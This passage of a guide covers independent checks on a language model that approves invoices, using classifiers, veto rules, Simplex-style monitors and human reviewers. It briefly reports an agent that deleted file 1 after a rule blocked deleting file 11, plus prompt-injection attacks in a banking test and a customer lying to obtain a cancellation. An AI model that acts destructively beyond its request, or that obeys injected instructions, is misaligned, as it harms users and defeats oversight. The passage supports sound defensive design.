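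The vote's one error came from its fallback rule. A server error prevented Gemini from answering, so the two remaining models had to agree on every code, and one of them left a code out. Ji's panel had a different flaw in its combining rule. The sceptic could veto a claim, but the program counted majorities first, so the advocate and the expert, whose errors were the most strongly correlated of any pair, could approve a claim before the veto applied.

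The better the checks are, the more the step that combines their verdicts matters. Suppose the company's payment program paid 1% of bad invoices regardless of the verdicts. If two independent checks together let through 1%, the share of bad invoices paid would roughly double to 2%. If they let through 5%, as in the company's test, it would rise only to about 6%.

This step is much easier to test than a language model. Each check can approve, refuse or return nothing, so two checks can produce only nine combinations, and staff can try them all. The program should hold the payment whenever a verdict is missing or late, and alert someone if that happens often.

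## Replacing the second language model with a classifier

A classifier, which sorts cases into fixed categories such as "pay" and "hold", can also provide a different second opinion. It can make more mistakes than a language model and still be the better check, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Suppose a language model errs on 2% of cases. Its checker could be a similar language model, which also errs on 2%, or a classifier that errs on 6%. The joint-error formula gives:

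| Checker | Checker's error rate | ρ | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar language model | 2% | 0.6 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Classifier | 6% | 0.1 | 0.45% | 7.1% |

In 10,000 cases, the second language model leaves about 122 shared errors, which neither system catches, while the classifier leaves about 45. The classifier also produces roughly 550 more disagreements, which somebody has to resolve. At €15 each, resolving them costs about €8,300, so the classifier is worth using if the average shared error costs more than about €110.

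The classifier leaves fewer shared errors than the second language model until ρ reaches about 0.33. If ρ stayed at 0.1, the classifier's error rate could rise to 29% before it lost this advantage, but it would then disagree with the first model on more than a quarter of all cases.

The same trade-off applies to the company's invoices. In the earlier test, the second language model missed 10% of bad invoices and stopped 50 of the 100 that the approver missed. A classifier that missed 20%, with a ρ of 0.1, would stop 68 of the same 100. If a fault occurred once every five years, the classifier would prevent €21,600 more in losses a year than the language model, enough to pay for 1,440 more false stops. The language model wrongly stopped 1% of invoices. If the classifier wrongly stopped more than 2.2%, the extra staff time would cost more than the added savings, assuming both checkers cost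 the same to run.

### Building a classifier for invoices

A classifier handles one decision class. Building one starts with choosing its features, the facts it receives about each case. These should come directly from the systems where they originate. For an invoice, they might include the difference between the amount billed and the amount ordered, the number of days since anyone changed the supplier's bank account, and whether the warehouse logged a delivery. Each feature has to have the value that was in the system when the approver made its decision. A field that records later disputes would reveal the answer during training but be empty when the classifier is in use.

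The classifier's training labels should come from actual outcomes. A payment counts as bad if, for example, the supplier never received the money or an auditor found that nobody had ordered the goods. Suppliers' statements take about 30 days to arrive, so staff should wait at least that long before labelling a payment as good. Some bad payments will still be labelled good because nobody noticed them, which is another reason to examine a random sample.

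Gradient-boosted trees are a common method for data in columns. The training program fits a small decision tree, which might flag large invoices whose bank account recently changed. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors and repeats this, often hundreds of times. The trees' combined output is a score.

The company should then set the classifier's cut-off to hold any invoice with more than about a 1.2% chance of being bad, because the costs that determined the approver's threshold also apply here. A cut-off of 50%, the default in many programs, would let through an invoice with a 40% chance of being forged. If the training data contained extra bad invoices to make up for their rarity, the scores will be too high, so staff should set the cut-off using invoices in their normal proportions.

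Finally, the company tests the classifier on later data. It might train on invoices from January to August, set the cut-off on September and October, and test on November and December. If it split the invoices at random instead, forgeries by the same fraudster could end up in both the training and test data, and the classifier would look better at spotting new fraud than it was. The company should also run the approver on the test invoices and count the bad ones that both the approver and the classifier miss.

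### How a classifier loses its independence

The quickest way to get labels is to have the language model write them, but that teaches the classifier to repeat the model's mistakes. The approver's past decisions are no better, because every forgery it accepted would be labeled a good invoice. If the test labels came from the same source, they would contain the same mistakes, and the classifier's accuracy would look excellent even if it repeated them.

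Features can contain the model's mistakes too. Singh, Bastos and Mulang argue in *Position* that companies should use language models mainly to extract structured data from documents and leave calculation to other components. That division suits many office tasks, but it would undermine this check. If the approver misread an invoice's amount and passed its reading to the classifier, the classifier would judge the wrong amount, however well it was trained.

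Training the classifier only on invoices that the model approved is also a mistake. These are the easiest to label, because the company sees what happens after a payment and usually never learns whether a rejected invoice was genuine. But suppose the model has always rejected invoices with altered dates. The classifier would have no examples of them, and if a new version of the model started to accept them, both systems could let them through. The company can fill this gap with invoices from before it used the model, rejected invoices that staff have investigated, and forgeries made for training. It should keep the 1,000 bad invoices from its shared-error test out of the training data.

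### Accuracy and cost

Classifiers are often at least as accurate as language models on tabular data. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows without tools. They compared it with eight standard methods, including gradient-boosted trees, on 11 small datasets. As they added columns, the language model was the only method whose accuracy fell. With about 16 columns or more, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common category.

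The model could find and copy a column that contained the answer, even among 60 others, so its difficulty was in combining many columns. Shorter numbers and smaller batches of rows did not help. Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that the model had memorized some well-known datasets, so the company should compare systems on its own unpublished records.

This result applies less to the company's approver, which reads one invoice at a time and does not have to learn from a table. A language model with tools could also write a program that trains gradient-boosted trees. And Garnelo works for a company that builds models for tables. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to use a language model as a classifier by pasting a spreadsheet of past invoices into its prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would cost about $80 to submit once, if the model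 could accept a table that large.

Small language models trained for one task can also do well. In *BoostLLM* (2026), an open model with 4 billion parameters beat a method based on the much larger GPT-4o by 6.1 percentage points with 64 labelled examples and by 3.0 with all available examples. GPT-4o is now old, so the gap to current models may differ.

Newer tabular models may add little. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared gradient-boosted trees with large models that were already trained on many tables and need no further training. The large models usually gained less than one percentage point of accuracy. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, classified a whole test set in 5 to 19 milliseconds, while one of the large models needed about 35 more seconds for each percentage point it gained.

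*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with small BERT-family models, which output a category instead of writing an answer. After training on each task, the small models were about as accurate as the large ones or better, at one-tenth to one-hundredth of the cost and response time. But their training used 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts per task, and few companies have that many labelled examples of their own mistakes.

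The saving on computing matters less at the company's scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run as two classifier-like models. But the sums were small. About 5,000 judgments cost six cents with one of the classifier-like models and about $20 with the most expensive language model in the main test. An invoice may take more reading than one of those judgments, but at 10,000 invoices a month, the staff who label examples, maintain the classifier and resolve disagreements are likely to cost more than the computing.

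### Do classifiers and language models fail on the same cases?

The most direct measurement comes from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. They compared language models with RoBERTa, a BERT-family model they had trained on examples labelled by people. In one dataset, the systems labelled tweets as civil or uncivil. For each pair of systems, the researchers took the tweets that at least one got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. This overlap averaged 52% between language models and 24% between a language model and RoBERTa. If errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 13%.

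All five language-model setups were wrong on 298 tweets, and RoBERTa was right on 182 of those. Two of the five setups used the same model with different prompts, which probably raised the overlap between their errors. In a second dataset, about threats, the error overlap was 63% between language models and 27% between language models and RoBERTa.

If every system had the same error rate, these overlaps would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 between language models and 0.2 to 0.3 between a language model and RoBERTa. The 0.6 in the example at the start of this section is realistic, but the 0.1 looks optimistic. At a ρ of 0.2 to 0.3, the classifier and the language model would both be wrong on 0.8% to 1.1% of cases. That is better than 1.2%, but perhaps not by enough to justify the extra disagreements. A classifier that used order and delivery records might do better than RoBERTa, which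 read the same text as the language models, but no study described here has measured this on business records.

RoBERTa also did badly on a rare category. In the second dataset, it missed 82% of the texts that people had labelled "unclear", compared with 52% for the best language model. There were only 120 such texts, which may have been too few to learn from, although the category was also vague. Bad invoices are rare too, and a company with only a few dozen examples would probably have a similar problem.

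Rao and Callison-Burch found far less independence. They tested two of what they call decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They had both decision models and three language models score essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, then compared the scores with human ratings.

The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases when they scored the items behind Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers on rating scales, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Because the models shared so many errors, sending a decision model's least confident answers to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single system, though it did save money.

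Some of these "errors" are debatable. Several people had rated the items in 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The sample also includes only errors that the decision models made confidently, whereas Timoneda and Vallejo Vera counted all errors.

A more important difference is that RoBERTa learned from human labels for the exact task, while the decision models, like the language models, worked from written criteria with no tuning. Decider is itself a retrained language model, and some of its training labels came from a GPT model closely related to one of the judges. Jev's developer does not disclose its training data. A system that outputs categories can therefore depend on language models as much as another language model would. Before buying a ready-made classifier, the company should ask who or what wrote its training labels.

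### Changing vendor instead

Switching the checker to another supplier's language model is much simpler. The company can reuse its prompt, needs labelled invoices only for testing, and can start within days. But the best models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra were equally accurate. Of the 43 passages that at least one of them got wrong, both got 27 wrong. Each model therefore made 35 errors, 77% of which were on passages the other also got wrong, giving a ρ of about 0.75. There were only two passages that all 44 models got wrong, so a better partner for either model may well exist.

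*Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a similar result for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. As judges of which of two answers was better, they were right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average ρ of 0.56. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between leading models and much weaker open ones:

| Systems compared | Task | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra | Financial passages | about 0.75 |
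| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 |
| Leading models from different suppliers | Choosing the better answer | 0.42 |
| Language models and trained RoBERTa | Tweets and threats | about 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Leading models and weaker open models | Choosing the better answer | 0.07 |

A low correlation is much less useful when the checker is often wrong, so the last row is not a strong argument for a cheap, weak checker. The weak models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. At those accuracies, a weak model would catch about 57% of a leading model's errors, and a leading model from another supplier would catch about 52%. The weak model would also disagree with the leading model on 35% of cases, compared with 11% for the other supplier's model.

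Changing vendor is still better for some work. A classifier needs fixed categories, so it could flag an email that mentions a refund but couldn't easily judge whether a free-form reply was correct. A company with very few labelled errors to train a classifier on may also have no alternative yet.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

Once the company has a classifier, it might train a second one on the same invoices and hope that the two make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues worked out when this helps. They consider a training procedure with some randomness, such as the order of the examples. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a classifier that gets a particular case wrong. If the company trained k classifiers on k separate sets of data, the chance that all of them got the case wrong would be q^k. The question is how close the company can get to q^k with only one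 set.

It can get fairly close if the errors come mainly from the randomness in training. Cohen and colleagues require that, with the random choices held fixed, two different sets of training data lead to the same answer on the case with probability at least 1 − s. They then prove that, as long as q is below one-half, the chance that all k runs fail is at most

(2q + √s)^k

for at least a share 1 − √s of possible training sets. If q is 5% and s is 1%, three runs would all fail at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of training sets. Three separate sets of data would bring that down to about 0.01%.

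Retraining doesn't help if the data lacks the necessary examples, such as the rare kind of qualified applicant that Cohen and colleagues describe. If such applicants make up a share p of the population, a sample of n people contains none of them with probability (1−p)^n. When the sample contains none, nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people who resemble them, however many models the company trains on it.

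If the group is one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it completely. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and to 1% with 4,600. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of growth in the data it needs.

For the company, the rare group might be genuine invoices from a new kind of supplier, or forgeries of a type it has never recorded. Staff can look for such invoices or make some instead of waiting for a random sample to include them. This is usually cheaper than labelling thousands more ordinary invoices.

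Another option is to split the data in half and train one classifier on each half. Cohen and colleagues show that this can make joint failure rarer than training one model on all the data and using it twice. Their guarantee applies when some rule of the chosen type could classify every case correctly, which is unlikely for invoices. With only a few hundred bad invoices, halving the data could also make both classifiers much worse. The approver and the classifier already benefit from learning from different data, because the approver learned mostly from general text and the classifier from the company's records.

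That advantage shrinks if the classifier is built on a pretrained language model. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a blind spot for a certain forgery, and every classifier built on such a model inherits it. Two classifiers built on the same pretrained model would have a 10% chance of both missing the forgery, compared with 1% if they were built on two independently trained models. Retraining only the final stage would not remove the blind spot.

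### Separate classifiers with shared features

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when many separately trained classifiers use the same features. It uses records of 4,197,168 job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. Pymetrics usually trained a classifier for each client by comparing at least 50 of the client's current employees with random people from the pymetrics database. The labels therefore differed between employers, but 12 of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

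On average, the classifiers recommended against 41.8% of applications. If every job had that rate and each decision were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be turned down for all of them, but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were turned down for all ten, compared with almost none under the same assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues used each job's own rejection rate for their baseline and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

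Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the classifiers, including ones for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 classifiers. But when the researchers limited the simulation to classifiers connected to each person's actual applications, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

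These rejections are not necessarily errors. Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, and even unrelated employers would reject weaker candidates more often. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent made-up applications to 108 large US firms and found rejections that looked independent. But the researchers had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, which would remove much of the reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the repeated rejection came from employers using the same vendor.

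The overall averages also hid differences between jobs. Across all applications, every racial group's recommendation rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's, the usual US threshold for investigating discrimination. But in 10.6% of positions, the rate for Black applicants fell below that threshold by a statistically significant margin. The company could miss a similar problem if it checked only its classifier's overall accuracy, so it should also compare false stops by type of supplier.

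The study suggests that training separate classifiers on different labels creates some diversity, but shared features limit it. If the company wants a second classifier, it should try different training records, such as the bank's account confirmations, before a different training method.

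## Blocking errors with deterministic veto rules

People write a veto rule out in full, so anyone can work out in advance exactly which invoices it will stop, which isn't possible with a classifier that learns its criteria from past cases. A rule cannot weigh evidence or flag an invoice just because it looks odd. But it runs no model, so a fault in the company's language model does not affect it, as long as the rule's data doesn't come from that model.

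### What a rule takes in and what it does

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a simple design for AI agents that change airline bookings. Before each change, a rule takes the proposed action's name, its details and the current contents of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The rule doesn't call a model or change any records. A rejection stops the action and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try something else.

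For the company, the action is a payment and the details are the supplier, amount and account. When a rule fires, the program holds the payment and queues it with the fact that triggered the rule, so the clerk knows what to check.

The wording of a rule can determine whether an action is blocked when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes prohibitions, which block an action while some condition holds, from preconditions, which block it until a condition holds. If the date of the last account change is blank, "Block if the account changed in the last 30 days" lets a payment through, while "Block unless the account has been unchanged for 30 days" holds it. The company should normally write its rules as preconditions.

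These are the main kinds of veto rule, with illustrative examples:

| Kind | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | No payment above €50,000 without a director's signature | Wrong payments below the limit |
| Match against records | No payment unless the amount agrees with the order | Errors in the records |
| Waiting period | No payment to a new supplier in its first ten days | A fraudster who waits |
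| List of permitted actions | The model can pay or hold an invoice but cannot edit the supplier file | Misuse of a permitted action |
| Logical check of a policy | No sequence of steps leads to payment without a recorded delivery | Anything the policy leaves out |

The first four kinds compare a few values. A logical check takes more work, because someone has to translate the written policy into formal statements that a program can check. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. The system uses the verification tool Dafny to establish that each step meets its conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible way to carry it out complies with the policy.

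*interwhen* (2026) has a language model translate policy rules into a formal specification, then write a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the original policy, so a program with a valid proof can still enforce a mistranslated rule. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which applies similar methods to agents' actions, also notes that the reliability of these methods depends on the translation into logic.

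### Why a rule can block but never approve

Each rule tests only one or two things. A rule that could approve payments to any account unchanged for a year would also approve paying a long-standing supplier for goods nobody had ordered. A rule that can only block cannot approve a bad payment, although it may stop good ones. An invoice that passes every rule still needs the approver's consent.

A block can lead to a different mistake if the model can try again. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to delete file 11, a rule wrongly blocked the deletion, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The company should therefore send blocked invoices to a clerk, not back to the model.

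### Why a rule must read from the source

Suppose someone changed a supplier's account on 3 November and the model, which has the date-reading defect, reports the change as 11 March. A rule that gets the date from the model will let the payment through, because the account appears to have been unchanged for months. The rule should take the account number from the payment instruction and the date from the accounting system's log. A nightly copy of the supplier file is not enough, because it would miss a change made on the morning of the payment.

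*ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules make the decision but a language model supplies some of the facts, such as where a value in the proposed action came from. This is safer than asking the model for a verdict, but the decision can still be wrong if the model gets a fact wrong. Yu and colleagues' system accepts facts only from software tool results and the user's own messages, so if an attacker tricks the agent into claiming that the user has approved a transfer, the claim has no effect on the rules.

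Reddy and colleagues tested this with a simulated customer who gave false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow. The agents handled the case correctly all 16 times with rules that read the booking records, and at most once in 16 without them.

### A rule for changed bank details

One rule the company could use is to make no payment to bank details changed in the last 30 days unless a clerk has called the supplier back. It would work like this:

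1. The program reads the account number in the payment instruction.
2. It looks up when anyone last changed that supplier's details in the accounting system.
3. If the change is less than 30 days old, or the date is missing, it holds the payment.
4. A clerk phones the supplier on a number recorded before the change.
5. If the supplier confirms the account, the clerk records the call and the program lifts the block.

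The invoice fault described earlier leads to 500 wrong payments. Suppose the rule stops 320 of them and also causes 40 false stops a month:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments per fault | 500 | 180 |
| Loss per fault | €600,000 | €216,000 |
| Average yearly loss, at one fault in five years | €120,000 | €43,200 |
| Yearly cost of false stops, at €15 each | none | €7,200 |

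The rule saves an average of €76,800 a year. False stops cost €7,200 a year, so the rule would be worth having unless upkeep cost more than €69,600 a year.

The figure of 320 is an assumption, and it would be far too high for some faults. If the model misread amounts, for example, few of the wrong payments would go to new accounts. But the rule would save enough to cover the cost of its false stops even if it caught only 30 of the 500.

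The calculation also leaves out the rule's value as an alarm. In a normal month it stops one or two payments a day, but during this fault it would stop about 12. If staff noticed the increase and found the fault in five days, only about 30 wrong payments would get through, for a loss of €36,000. The rule also covers genuine invoices paid into the wrong account, which daily reconciliation misses.

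A fraudster who learned of the rule could change the details and wait 31 days before sending an invoice. The company could close this gap by requiring a call before the first payment to any new account, however long ago the change was made.

### Interlocks and the Simplex design

Engineers have long used simple protective devices, such as interlocks, to prevent complicated machinery from running in a dangerous state. At the Large Hadron Collider, interlocks link people's access to the tunnel with the state of the accelerator. According to Sakharov, ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, also has a separate safety system that can override its ordinary control software and put equipment into a safe state. A protective action should not depend unnecessarily on anything whose failure could have caused the danger, so a veto rule should not depend on the language model's reading of an invoice.

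The Simplex design applies this idea to software. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which controller to use.

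*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that nobody has been able to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, remove or alter them, and a small verified program then checks that they are in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

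Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's controller, by then in use for over 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the simpler controller can handle.

A monitor may be able to check whether the system would remain stable after a command, even though it often cannot check whether the command is the right one. In Sha's account of Simplex, the monitor always rejects a command that might lead to instability and allows any other command, even if it may not be the right one. Similarly, the bank-details rule can check whether the account is new but not whether the invoice is genuine.

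An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by performing a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The company can usually hold a payment instead. A hospital could not hold a payment for medicines for long, so it would also need a quick way to verify and pay urgent invoices.

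### Evidence from AI agents

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how far fixed rules could enforce written policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Language models had generated the medical policy. Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures, most often checking an action's details before it ran.

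Rules could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Some of these requirements become enforceable if rewritten. For example, "offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks" could become "block compensation until the customer writes the word 'compensation'", but that rule would deny compensation to a customer who asked for their money back. Veto rules therefore suit the company's invoices better than its emails, where most errors are in what the reply says.

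Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the rules. The agents had the full policy in their prompts in both cases:

| Agent | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
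| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The rules blocked every action that would have broken these requirements. The agents also completed more tasks with the rules in place, though chance could explain the gains for the airline. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps an agent find a permitted alternative.

Reddy and colleagues found a similar gain. Four rules raised the share of airline tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same improvement. But the rules varied greatly in accuracy. One that blocked ineligible cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, while one about baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. The researchers wrote the rules from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so the baggage rule's poor record is a good reason to measure each rule separately.

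The rules did not help in a simulated shop whose software already blocked forbidden actions. Before writing a rule, the company should therefore check whether its accounting system can enforce the same condition.

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones break fewer rules, but the rules still fired in 43 of 250 runs when Reddy and colleagues tested GPT-5.2.

Yu and colleagues, who work for the company Corners, had a language model write the rules from a policy. An airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes to records without the rules and in 2.6% with them. In a banking test, attackers who hid instructions in the documents an agent read achieved their goal in 46.5% of cases without the rules and in none with them.

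In a test on the workplace messaging service Slack, the rules cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. They blocked messages to people, channels and web addresses that the user had not named, but many tasks required the agent to find these by reading. In the banking test, the share fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%, which could be due to chance.

One banking task closely resembles the company's work. The user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule stopped payments to the attacker's account, but it also stopped the genuine payment. If the company blocked every account it knew only from an invoice, it would never pay a new supplier, so a rule like this needs a way to lift the block, such as a phone call.

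### How rules fail

A rule does not stop errors that its writers did not anticipate. In 8 of 288 cases in the banking test, the agent sent an attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, and the policy allowed it. The company's bank-details rule would likewise allow a forged invoice from a dishonest supplier whose account had not changed for years.

Thresholds can also become outdated without anyone changing the rule. Suppose the company starts paying invoices after 60 days instead of 30. A fraudster who sends new bank details with an invoice will then have an account that is 60 days old when the payment is due, and the rule will not block the payment. Staff should therefore review the rules whenever they change a payment procedure, as well as when they change the model.

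Staff may also override a rule out of habit. With 40 false stops a month and one fault every five years, they would handle about 2,400 false stops between faults. If they started recording calls they had not made and let through half of the bad payments the rule stopped, the yearly saving would fall from €76,800 to €38,400.

A wrong rule can itself be a common-cause fault. In Yu and colleagues' system, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action first became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. Two of the blocked tools performed the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Two rules that work separately can also block each other. For example, the company might require a recorded call before approving a payment, while its phone log accepts calls only for approved payments.

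Google had a much larger failure of this kind. Its cloud checks each incoming request against policies, such as limits on customer usage. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new kind of check on 29 May 2025. They released it one region at a time, but the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the release did not reveal the defect.

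On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The checking program crashed in every region, and many requests to Google's services failed. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also disabled the system Google used to tell customers about outages, so Google's first notice came about an hour late.

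When AI models share a safety check, its failure can affect all of them at once. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted the safety filter that all Gemini models share. For almost two hours, customers got more errors from every Gemini model on Google's Vertex AI service.

### Testing a rule before and after release

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, but this consistency also makes rules easier to test than a language model. The company can start by testing them on its own past cases.

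Yu and colleagues tested their rules by replaying records of an agent that had worked without them and counting how often each rule would have blocked an action in a successful run. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model had turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule's structure was sound, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

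The company could run its bank-details rule on last year's 120,000 invoices. It should expect the rule to stop about 480 of them. If the rule stops 50,000 or none, something is wrong. The company should also run the rule on its 1,000 known bad invoices to see which ones the rule catches.

Staff should test boundary cases, including accounts that changed 29, 30 and 31 days ago, a blank date, a future date, and a supplier who changed accounts twice in a week. *ToolGuardian* also recommends scenarios from people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which someone alters a rule to see whether the tests detect the change. If "30 days" becomes "3 days" and every test still passes, the tests are too weak.

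The company can release the rule in stages. It can start by having the rule record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything, and then apply the rule to a tenth of its suppliers before extending it to the rest. Later changes to the rule's settings or data also need a staged release, because Google released its program in stages but not the policy that crashed it.

The rule should have one named owner who reviews the stops each month, approves changes and has the authority to switch the rule off. The owner should also check that the rule still works, because a month with no stops could mean that it is broken. A weekly test invoice, payable to a new account that the company owns, would reveal a broken rule at little risk.

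When a veto rule cannot run, the program can either let payments through or hold them, and its designers need to decide which. Reddy and colleagues' rules let an action proceed if the rule crashes, and Google decided after its outage that requests should continue when a check fails. That keeps a service running, but it can be a poor choice for payments. In August 2025, German banks blocked more than €10 billion in PayPal payments, according to a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report cited in The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025). The newspaper reported that PayPal's fraud-screening system had largely or entirely stopped working. PayPal confirmed only a temporary interruption that affected "certain transactions", according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*.

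If the rule stopped working for a day and every payment went through, the company would lose only about €210 on average, because a fault is in progress on about one day in 60 and the rule saves €12,800 on each of those days. But the same problem could cause both the fault and the rule's failure. A corrupted supplier file, for example, might crash the rule and misdirect payments, and the company would then lose the full €12,800 a day. Holding 333 payments for a day costs very little if the program checks and releases them automatically once the rule is running again. The company should therefore hold payments when the rule fails, and the rule's owner should decide what to do if the problem lasts more than a day or two.

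## Using people as the independent check

A person can notice an error that no rule covers, such as an invoice for repairs to a machine the company sold last year. Clerks can also phone a supplier or ask the warehouse for evidence the model doesn't have. But a clerk who opens an invoice that the model has already marked "approved" may look mainly for reasons to agree. The review then takes staff time and catches few of the model's errors.

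A human reviewer's independence depends largely on what they see and when they see it. A clerk who relies on the supplier file will repeat the file's errors, just as a second model would, even without seeing the first model's answer.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way. The three experiments had 1,372 participants in all.

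In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the assistant and 121 could not. When those who consulted it got a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, people followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time and replaced it with the right one only 19.7% of the time. A reviewer who behaved like this would catch about a fifth of the model's errors, while the company's second language model caught half.

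The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that agreeing with an AI does not show that a person relied on it if their own first answer was the same. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. Having an assistant with the wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People with the assistant were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

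AI can mislead professionals too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) reports a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their work on many tasks, but on one task that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Experience may help a little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI gave a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%.

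Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes is easy, but it may not reduce their errors much. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. On the cases that a simulated AI got wrong, people made errors 4% of the time without the AI, 35% with it, and 32% with both the AI and a warning. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when the error rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it.

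Shaw and Nave got a larger improvement by paying people for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. People then rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which helped. The company seldom learns immediately whether an invoice was genuine, but it knows the answer for any false invoice it plants itself.

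### Do AI errors pass into human forecasts?

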